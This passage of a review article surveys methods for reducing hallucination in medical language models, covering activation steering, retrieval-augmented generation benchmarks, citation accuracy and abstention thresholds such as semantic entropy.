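Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a model that resists false claims also resists true ones. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then told the model that the answer was wrong and asked it to check the record again, without revealing the right value. In 100 cases, Gemma never rejected information that the record supported, and MedGemma did so twice. However, MedGemma's hallucination gate averaged 0.993 on these justified complaints. The gate seems to respond to being told that an answer is wrong, whether or not the user is right.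 The low failure count is encouraging, but it depends on the model finding the correct value in the record despite steering at nearly full strength.

Steering made MedGemma take 1.85 times as long to run and Gemma 1.03 times as long. MedGemma's increase might be acceptable for a model this small, but it is hard to call negligible.

### What the pressure test covers

In all these sequences, the user supplied the false fact. Accepting it is a faithfulness error caused by a false premise, which is quite different from inventing a dose or a journal reference unprompted. A model could resist every false claim in the test and still tell a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily. The study is good evidence about accepting users' false claims but provides almost no evidence about unprompted fabrication.

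The correction test also treated the record as correct every time, so it does not cover cases like the earlier example of a clerk who mistakenly typed "10 mg daily". Tripathi and colleagues trained their directions to favour the record over the user, so steering could make the model repeat the clerk's mistake even when a doctor correctly objects.

Grading was mostly automatic, with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, judging the responses. To check its judgments, three people with research experience in AI for healthcare compared 18 pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced them. All three reviewers and the automated judge chose the same answer in every pair. This suggests that the judge handles clear cases well, but the pairs came from only three patient records, and the study does not describe the reviewers as clinicians. The judge's confidence ratings were not much use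 for finding doubtful cases, because it gave the maximum rating in 94.4% of comparisons, while the reviewers' average rating reached the maximum in 16.7%.

A smaller comparison of 20 model configurations, with ten patient records each, shows how much of this problem is specific to weaker models. It used five levels of pressure and scored resistance from 0 to 1. These are the scores when the user cited a doctor's authority:

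| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, unsteered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, steered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, unsteered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, steered | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters, unsteered | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 253 billion parameters, unsteered | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unsteered | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
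| Sonnet 5, unsteered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 1.0 at every level without steering. With so few records, differences of 0.1 mean little, but steering clearly brought two small models up to a level that several much larger ones already reached.

That could still be valuable to a hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own computers, because Tripathi and colleagues ran their main models on a single consumer graphics card. But a better prompt might achieve the same result. The researchers gave every model the same short instruction to use the patient record and deliberately did no further prompt engineering, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against a model that had been told not to change a correct answer under pressure.

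### MEDASSESS-X and the limits of one-word answers

Steering has also improved answers to medical questions that put no pressure on the model. Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, built MEDASSESS-X to show that steering could replace expensive medical retraining. It takes the average activations for correct answers, subtracts the average for incorrect ones, and adds the result to the model's activations near the last layer. It has separate steering directions for triage, medical literature and advice to patients, and a small classifier chooses between them for each question.

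Nine models had to label 216 medical statements true or false. On average, the full system raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.84, or about 13 more correct answers per model. The error rate on safety-critical items fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Steering in random directions lowered it only to 0.19, so a general disturbance of the model cannot explain most of the improvement. An intermediate steering strength again worked best, with a safety error rate of 0.15 at a strength of 0.5, 0.11 at 1.0 and 0.13 at 1.5.

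Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent, though. The results for the nine individual models average to a smaller drop in safety errors, from about 0.19 to 0.12. Ray and colleagues also write that steering added 7% to 9% to the running time, but their measurements show every model running faster with it. Neither problem overturns the main finding, but both are reasons to replicate the study.

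The larger limitation is that steering can favour a particular answer word without improving the judgement behind it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with questions about social norms. They found a steering direction while the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then changed which letter stood for which judgement. Steering still mostly favoured the old letter. Its effect on the old letters was 3.0 to 4.1 on their scale, compared with 4.6 before the change, while its effect on the intended judgement ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. An ITI-style method showed the same pattern in three models. On another set of moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning, so the problem is common but not universal.

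MEDASSESS-X could have a similar weakness. If the correct answers used to build a direction were more often "False" than "True", the direction would partly encode the word "False". Steering with it would then raise the score of any model that says "True" too readily, without giving the model better access to medical facts. Comparison with random directions does not rule this out, because random directions do not consistently push the model toward either word. Repeating the test with different answer words, as Gao and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

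Even a real improvement in true-or-false judgements might not carry over to written advice. A true-or-false question checks only one statement at a time and, like a multiple-choice exam, never requires the model to produce a dose itself. Written advice is also longer, and a change to the activations that is harmless for one word may degrade the text when repeated over several hundred, much as Dong and colleagues' decoding correction garbled the later part of one model's answers.

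Some evidence favours steering. Gao and colleagues also tested three published steering directions on open-ended questions in two older Llama models. The hallucination direction had the expected effect in both multiple-choice and written answers, but the refusal direction worked only in multiple choice, and the sycophancy direction worked only in written answers. A multiple-choice test is therefore a reasonable first check on a steering method, but it cannot replace a test on written answers.

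### CASAL: training the effect into the model

Steering during generation requires extra software that runs with every answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, developed CASAL, which avoids this by training the effect of steering into the model's weights. CASAL teaches the model to answer the questions it can get right and decline the rest, whereas ITI pushes the model towards true answers.

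CASAL first has the model answer each training question ten times. It labels a question known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discards the rest. It then averages the activations at one layer, at the last token of the question, separately for the known and unknown groups. The difference between the two averages is the steering direction.

For each question x, CASAL calculates a target activation:

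- unknown question: t(x) = a(x) + α(ā_unknown − ā_known)
- known question: t(x) = a(x) + α(ā_known − ā_unknown)

Here a(x) is the original activation and ā is a group average. The targets move the two groups further apart. The researchers then train part of that single layer to minimise the squared distance between its output and the targets. After training, the model needs no steering while it writes.

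On three sets of short general-knowledge questions, CASAL reduced hallucination by about 30% to 40%, where hallucination means attempting to answer a question the model doesn't know the answer to. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800. It caused few unnecessary refusals of known questions on two of the sets; on TriviaQA, the refusal rate for these questions went from 7.9% to 7.3%. On the third set, PopQA, however, accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1%.

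Declining to answer is probably better than steering towards an answer when the model lacks the fact altogether. But Yang and colleagues used questions with short, settled answers, whereas a model often has only part of the information needed to answer a medical question. For example, it may identify the right drug for a rare disease but not the right dose for a patient with kidney failure. A method that classifies whole questions as known or unknown may then either suppress the correct drug or let through a guessed dose. The discarded middle group could also matter in medicine because it contains the questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time.

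CASAL also sets the boundary between questions the model answers and questions it declines during training. If a guideline changes the following month, the model will still give the old recommendation rather than decline to answer.

### Steering longer clinical text

Two studies are closer to how clinicians use language models. Both use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves, so researchers can choose what to steer.

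*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) applies this approach to models that write reports from medical images. It changes one feature at a time to find out which type of clinical error each feature controls. This task is more relevant than labelling statements as true or false because the model has to write the findings itself. The study scores the reports with GREEN, an automatic measure of clinical errors.

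Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for features that correspond to groups of diseases, such as heart and circulatory diseases. They used thousands of hospital discharge summaries whose billing codes show the main diagnosis. Steering along the resulting directions improved diagnostic accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points in the Qwen models they tested. Giving models a role in the prompt that suited the case improved accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The two experiments may not be directly comparable, but the difference is another reason to test steering against a good prompt.

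These directions represent the topic of a case rather than whether a claim is true. Steering a model towards heart disease may help when the patient has heart disease and mislead it when the patient doesn't. The improvement in diagnosis is therefore only indirect evidence about hallucination.

In the study's blinded evaluation, clinicians compared answers that differed in how strongly the disease features were active. Where the difference was largest, they preferred the answer with the stronger activation 76% of the time. This suggests that the features carry information about answer quality, but it does not show that artificially strengthening them produces answers clinicians would prefer. None of these steering studies reports a test in which clinicians compared steered and unsteered written answers to the same medical questions.

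## Giving the model sources to answer from: retrieval

Retrieval can give a model information it hasn't learned. For example, a hospital can add a new guideline to the document collection without retraining the model. Decoding and steering can only bring out what the model has already learned. A systematic review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, found that researchers have studied retrieval more widely than any other remedy for hallucination in healthcare.

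One argument for retrieval is that medical advice changes. In 2021 the American Heart Association updated its 2007 guideline on giving antibiotics before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, report that GPT-4o still cited the 2007 version without retrieval. Even a model that remembered all its training text would lack a hospital's own protocols and the patient's record. Retrieval also makes answers easier to check, because a doctor who reads "methotrexate once a week" next to a numbered recommendation can look up that recommendation.

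Retrieval seems to help, but only modestly on average. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cite a meta-analysis with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. If a model got 60% of questions right without retrieval, that would mean about 67% with it. Individual studies range from large gains to losses, and much of the variation comes from how systems carry out the steps between the question and the answer.

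### From question to cited answer

Vollmer and colleagues published the settings of their whole retrieval system, which makes the system a useful example. Its source was a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer.

To build the collection, a program first splits each document into short passages, because the few relevant lines could be hard to find in a whole guideline. The German team used passages of about 400 tokens and overlapped neighbouring passages by 64 tokens, so that a sentence on a boundary would usually appear whole in one of them. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

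Next, the system forms a query, most simply by using the user's question as typed. But a question like "How should this patient start methotrexate?" doesn't mention pregnancy, so it may not resemble the passage that warns about birth defects. Some systems therefore have a language model rewrite the question, or draft an answer and search with the draft.

To find passages, the system converts the query into a vector q and compares it with each passage vector p by cosine similarity:

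cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This kind of search can miss an exact drug name or recommendation number, so the German team also ran a keyword search and merged the two ranked lists. Each passage received the score

1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)

A passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, higher than a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307).

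The system then selects from these candidates. In the German system, a second model (a reranker) read the question together with each of the 20 best passages and kept five. The language model then answers the question using the selected passages, ideally naming the source of each claim. It generates citations the same way it generates other text, so it can name the wrong passage or a publication that does not exist.

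Losses compound across these stages. Suppose the search finds the necessary passage for 80% of questions, the selection step keeps it in 85% of those cases, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time. All three stages succeed for about 61% of questions (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90). Improving the search from 80% to 90% would raise the total to 69%, while a model that always used the passage correctly would raise it to 68%. In the remaining cases, the model may still answer correctly from its training, but it may also answer from an irrelevant passage, which can be worse than having no passage.

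Huang describes three ways to find out which stage is failing. Researchers can give the model a verified passage directly, replace that passage with a plausible false one, or move it to a different place in the prompt. If the model answers correctly when given the verified passage, the search failed. If moving the passage changes the answer, the model has trouble using the passages it receives.

### Small studies with opposite results

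Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported an early success with Med-RISE in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety*. They tested the system on four models that are now old. Med-RISE rewrites the question, searches a local medical collection and 200 approved websites, and summarises the results. It then splits the draft answer into separate claims, removes those the retrieved text does not support, and applies 24 safety rules.

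Two physicians checked the models' step-by-step reasoning for hallucinations on 200 questions drawn from each of four datasets, and a senior physician settled disagreements. The share of responses with a hallucination fell by 17.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 12.8 for GPT-4, 18.0 for Vicuna-13B and 11.8 for ChatGLM-6B. On MedQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 70.0%, but Vicuna's rose only from 27.0% to 28.5%, perhaps because the weaker model could not apply the retrieved evidence to a complex case. The study compared the full system with the bare model, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from the claim filter rather than from better evidence.

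Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested retrieval on 100 fictional consultations they wrote about iodine-based contrast agents, which make blood vessels and organs visible on CT scans. Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, hallucinated in 8% of its answers without retrieval and in none with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, for example, the model gave a total dose of 5–10 mL without retrieval, but with retrieval it calculated 22.5–30 mL from the child's weight. Retrieval also led the model to include information it had left out, such as the risk of a thyroid crisis in a patient with an overactive thyroid.

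Zero hallucinations in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A single radiologist judged the answers. Wada and colleagues explain that "zero" refers to clinically dangerous misinformation. Three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) also made no such errors, even without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval. The result therefore mainly supports retrieval for hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers and have to use a small model.

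Rewthamrongsris and colleagues found much less benefit from retrieval. They gave ten models access to the 2021 endocarditis guideline and asked each of 28 true-or-false questions about it five times. An earlier study had tested three of the models without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it.

This is weak evidence that retrieval does harm. Neither decline was statistically significant, and each question was worth 3.6 percentage points. The companies could also have changed their models between the two studies. When the researchers added the sentence "You are an experienced dentist" to the prompt, Gemini scored slightly higher with retrieval than without it, and only Claude still scored lower. In a letter about the study, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse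 (2026) argue that results like these should be attributed to the whole "prompted system", including the prompt and search settings, and not to retrieval in general.

The study shows that giving a model the right guideline does not ensure accurate answers. With the same document and no dentist prompt, accuracy ranged from 83.6% for DeepSeek Reasoner to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is worse than guessing. The scoring may explain part of this. It counted any uncertain reply or refusal as wrong, so a model that received an irrelevant passage and gave an uncertain reply would have scored below one that guessed. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues also note that the guideline puts its antibiotic regimens mainly in tables, which are hard to search as text, and that large models had probably seen such a well-known guideline in training.

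### One cancer guideline, with and without retrieval

The German benchmark gives a better estimate of retrieval's effect because it tested the same models with and without the guideline. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician wrote 50 questions covering oral cancer from risk factors to rehabilitation. The reference answers came from the guideline.

In the first round, six systems answered every question three times, which produced 900 answers. Three specialists in oral and maxillofacial surgery rated each answer for accuracy from 1 to 5 and recorded whether it contained any hallucination:

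| System | Source | Accuracy | Hallucination | Cited the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT (GPT-5) | Guideline | 3.80 | 7.3% | 89.3% |
| ConsensusGPT (GPT-5) | Scientific literature | 3.50 | 11.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 2.86 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | None | 2.63 | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 2.62 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 2.54 | 10.0% | 25.3% |

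The system with the guideline was the most accurate but hallucinated more often than three of the four models without sources. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that it sometimes misread the passages. It may also have made more errors because answers that name chapters and evidence levels contain more details that can be wrong. However, the underlying models also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

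The researchers therefore ran a second round with five base models, each with and without their own retrieval system. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with the reference answers without being told which condition they came from:

| Base model | Accuracy, without → with retrieval | Hallucination, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
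| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

Across the five models, retrieval reduced the number of answers with a hallucination from 106 of 250 to 10 of 250. The accuracy gains were statistically significant for Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS but not for the two stronger models. Retrieval also shortened the answers from 484 words to 264, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that can be false, but the reduction in hallucination remained large after the researchers adjusted for length. The share of answers with a hallucination also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 new questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline from the same specialty.

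The specialists could not confirm this independently because they could tell which answers used retrieval. Although a program had deleted the citations, they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. They also scored more generously in the second round, when the Custom GPT's average rose from 3.80 to 4.78. The automated judge's scores agreed closely with the specialists' scores, but Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores could reflect the same expectations.

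The choice of questions also favoured retrieval. Seventeen of the 50 questions asked about grades of evidence or strengths of recommendation, which a model can hardly work out from general medical knowledge. The prompt told every model to provide recommendation grades where possible, which probably encouraged the models without the guideline to invent them. The answer key came from the same 2021 document that the retrieval system searched. The 42% rate without retrieval is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models mislead doctors. The benchmark is much better evidence that retrieval stops models from inventing the contents of a particular guideline, and that this benefit extends to GPT-5.

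When the researchers skipped the search and gave one model, DeepSeek, the correct section of the guideline directly, its accuracy rose from 4.44 with ordinary retrieval to 4.96, and the judge found no hallucinations. Better searching and selection could therefore improve the answers noticeably, even though the search's five passages already contained 92% of the relevant guideline sections by the team's measure of recall.

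### Where the evidence gets lost

The German system searched one document known to contain the answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval under harder conditions, with a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, textbooks and clinical guidelines. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without the 16 highest-ranked passages.

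The study assessed each stage, from retrieving passages to answering the question. For each question, the researchers had a list of "must-have statements", facts that an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students checked which passages contained these facts and which passages the models cited. Nine residents or clinical fellows judged whether the answers were true and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The two groups made 80,482 judgements in total.

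The search was the weakest stage. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any part of a must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. All the passages together covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, those GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%. The search program ranks passages by their similarity to the question, but a finding that separates two diagnoses may not resemble the question. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

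Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of answers without any false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o (12 fewer answers out of 200) and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. These differences are small, and the experts agreed only moderately in their judgements (0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Still, the results make it unlikely that a basic search of a huge collection greatly reduces hallucination in these models.

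The omissions are easier to explain. This table shows how completely the answers covered the must-have statements, depending on what happened to the supporting passage:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

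When the search missed a fact, both models became less likely to mention it, even though they had often included it when answering from memory. They seem to have limited their answers to what the passages contained. For the woman starting methotrexate, a search that returned only dosing advice could lead a model to drop a pregnancy warning it would otherwise have given. The middle row is harder to interpret, because a model that leaves out a fact would not be expected to cite the passage that contains it.

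Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to repair the two weak stages. To improve the search, they had each model answer the question from memory and used that answer as the query. To improve the selection, they trained a small model on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. They tested the repaired system on new questions, including 1,278 published cases from the JAMA medical journals in which the model had to choose a diagnosis or next step. The table gives the change in accuracy on these cases compared with no retrieval:

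| Model | Basic retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 points | −1.0 point |

The improved system beat basic retrieval for all nine models tested on medical exam questions. It also beat answering without retrieval for all but the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. A strong model has already learned most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still make its answers worse. The German results are partly consistent with this, because GPT-5 also gained little accuracy there, although it invented far fewer details of a document it had not memorised. The exam questions and published cases rarely depend on new guidelines, local protocols or a patient's own record, which are the strongest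 reasons to use retrieval in a hospital.

Searching with the model's own answer can make a wrong first answer look well sourced. In one child's case, Llama's first answer suggested parvovirus, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. Even after filtering, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant.

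A system could reduce this risk by searching separately for each plausible diagnosis. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a question into diagnostic options and looks for evidence on each in Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. The study reports consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy across 25 models, including GPT-5, using 104 questions, with 65 further board-style questions as a check. This is encouraging, but answering radiology questions from a specialised reference site is closer to the German setting than to an open search of the medical literature.

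### When a passage is outdated or contradicts the model's memory

A passage can be relevant and still be wrong for the patient. The collection may contain both the 2007 and 2021 endocarditis guidelines, and a search based on similarity won't necessarily rank the newer one higher. Systems therefore need a rule for weighing sources by date and authority. When its sources disagree, Med-RISE prioritizes its approved websites over its local collection, which its developers update once a year. That rule helps prevent answers based on an old textbook, but it could also let a recent news item on an approved site override a guideline that is still valid.

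Counting how many passages agree is not a safe alternative because, as Huang notes, several retrieved passages may come from the same article, so their agreement adds little. Labeling each passage with its origin and letting the model weigh them may be better, but the measured benefit is small. In one non-medical experiment that Huang reviews, keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one test and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

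Retrieved passages can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If a model has learned an old dose thoroughly, it may give that dose even when the passage states the new one. Context-aware decoding is one way to address this, and a simpler one is to instruct the model to cite a source for every claim.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems* (Pawlik and Deniziak, 2026) tested such an instruction on 500 MedQA questions, with passages drawn from 18 medical textbooks. Six open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters answered under four prompts: one without passages, one with passages but no special instructions, one requiring a citation for every claim, and one instructing the model to reason through the case like a physician.

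The citation rule did not keep the models to their sources. A program still classified 87–88% of the sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported by the passages. The program compared strings of characters, so it could reject a correct paraphrase, and the figure is a poor measure of how many sentences were false. But Pawlik and Deniziak also found that Llama and the Gemma 2 models often gave a medically correct answer from memory although the passages did not support it, or cited sources that did not exist. Command R kept to its passages but drew wrong conclusions from them when they were incomplete.

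The physician-style prompt lowered accuracy in all six models and produced the longest answers, with 95–98% of sentences classified as unsupported. Long explanations give a model more room to add material from memory. Some of the fall in accuracy may be an artefact, because the program counted an answer only if it found the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and a model can easily drop that format after a long explanation. Pawlik and Deniziak recommend the citation rule as the safest of the four prompts. Their results support using it to expose claims without a source, but a hospital would still have to check the citations.

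### Citations that do not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Readers tend to check at most whether the source exists.

Models fail even at this level. In the evaluation by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 11.1% of the references in GPT-4o's answers and 34.5% of those in Llama's did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49.34% of the newer model's citations for orthopaedic guidelines were correct in every bibliographic detail. The study counted minor typographical errors as failures, so many of the other citations may still lead to a real article.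 It did not check whether the articles supported the claims.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a method for checking whether cited web pages support a model's answers. The model answers a medical question in two or three sentences and gives a web address for every fact. SourceCheckup then splits the answer into single medical facts and has a language model look for each one in the cited page. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the sources did not always fully support the answers, even when the links worked and the model had searched the web.

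Results from the German benchmark are consistent with this. Vollmer and colleagues used their retrieval logs to measure how often citations could be traced to the guideline text that the model had received. With retrieval, the rate was 89% for GPT-5 but only 51–65% for the other four models. Without retrieval, the rate was necessarily zero because the models had received no passages to cite, so it is not a useful comparison.

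A citation can also pass a quick check and still mislead. When a user asked about ibuprofen, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose and cited a real study in which participants had taken 400 mg. That study examined how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe. A doctor who searched the article for "400 mg" would find it. A language model used to check citations can make a similar mistake if it only looks for matching facts.

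Retrieval-based answers can still contain hallucinations, and readers can rarely trace each fact to its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* tries to address both problems by verifying each claim after the model has written its answer. This requires a reliable verifier, however, and the verifiers tested on the European heart guidelines raised many false alarms.

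The quality of citations matters because doctors rely on them. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it shows its sources. Checking references is useful if the physician reads the source, but a poor citation can make a false answer more convincing to a physician who only notices that the journal is respectable.

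Search assistants built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, depend heavily on this trust. Kim, Sohn and colleagues did not test such products, but they note that earlier evaluations often measured the accuracy or quality of answers, or the type of references returned. These evaluations can fail to detect when an assistant finds the right article but leaves out its main warning. ConsensusGPT, a related product for searching the literature, had the highest hallucination rate of the six systems in the first round of the German benchmark, despite ranking second for accuracy. This result comes from one system answering 50 questions about a single cancer, so it is weak evidence about other assistants, but it is a reason to test each one for both accuracy and hallucination.

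Rewthamrongsris and colleagues tested their best retrieval system, which used DeepSeek Reasoner, in a pilot study with five postgraduates in oral surgery and five final-year dental students. Participants answered the 28 endocarditis questions alone, then again at least a month later with the system's help. The postgraduates' average score rose from 85.0% to 86.4% and the students' fell from 82.9% to 79.3%, but neither change was significant. Both groups took about 70% longer with the system. No group answered the questions by consulting the guideline directly, so the study does not show whether the system was any better than the document it searched.

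## Letting the model decline to answer: abstention

No decoding, steering or search method can supply a fact that is missing from the model, the documents and the question. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so even a perfect model would have to ask for it or decline to name a dose.

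Supporters of abstention argue that some errors will always remain, so a safe system should detect its doubtful answers and hand those questions to a person. A confident error can do more harm than no answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, point out that hallucinations are hard to detect in a busy clinic because they sound as confident as correct content.

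### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and declining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a right answer gains one point, an error loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). When an error loses as much as a right answer gains (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 0.9 when L is 9 and to 0.99 when L is 99. A wrong dose of methotrexate is far worse than a wrong date for a clinical trial, so one system may need several thresholds.

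In most medical exams, a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one, so L is 0. The threshold is then also 0, and a model scores best by always guessing.

In a simple example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. With a threshold, it gives only 600 of those answers, and 570 of them are right:

| | Answers everything | Declines below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 800 | 570 |
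| Wrong answers given | 200 | 30 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 400 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 20% | 5% |
| Score if L = 1 | 600 | 540 |
| Score if L = 9 | −1,000 | 300 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The threshold prevents 170 errors but also withholds 230 correct answers, so it is worth using only if preventing one error matters more than giving about 1.35 correct answers (230/170).

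Huang also defines joint risk, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. It equals coverage multiplied by selective risk, or 3% in this example. Joint risk can fall just because a system answers fewer questions. If the model had declined 400 questions at random, its joint risk would have fallen from 20% to 12%, but its selective risk would have stayed at 20%. A useful evaluation therefore reports selective risk together with coverage.

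### Estimating the chance of an error

The rule needs an estimate of p. One can ask the model how confident it is, or ask whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True". Another approach uses the probabilities of the words in the answer. Perplexity, a common measure of this kind, is low when the model assigned each word a high probability. But perplexity reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. A model that splits its probability between "once a week" and "weekly" will have a higher perplexity even though both phrases mean the same thing.

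A system can also generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the decoding, and count how many agree. Agreement is easy to count when the answers are letters in a multiple-choice exam but harder with free text, where two answers can mean the same thing but share few words.

Semantic entropy solves this problem by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first sample about ten answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. The spread of the answers across clusters is

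H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in cluster i. Suppose that seven of ten answers recommend methotrexate once a week, two recommend it daily and one recommends it twice a week. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. The system declines when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

This version uses only counts, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial model that doesn't provide word probabilities. The full version weights each answer by its probability, and the two perform about equally well. Both take a lot of computation, because every question requires ten answers and comparisons between them.

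Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that change from one sampled answer to the next. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call such errors confabulations, but Kim, Gal and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite, an error the model repeats however the question is worded.

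Long answers need an extra step because they can contain both right and wrong claims. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. They treated a claim as doubtful if the new answers varied in meaning. In a test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true. A clinical version could flag a doubtful dose without rejecting the rest of the answer.

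### What a conformal guarantee promises

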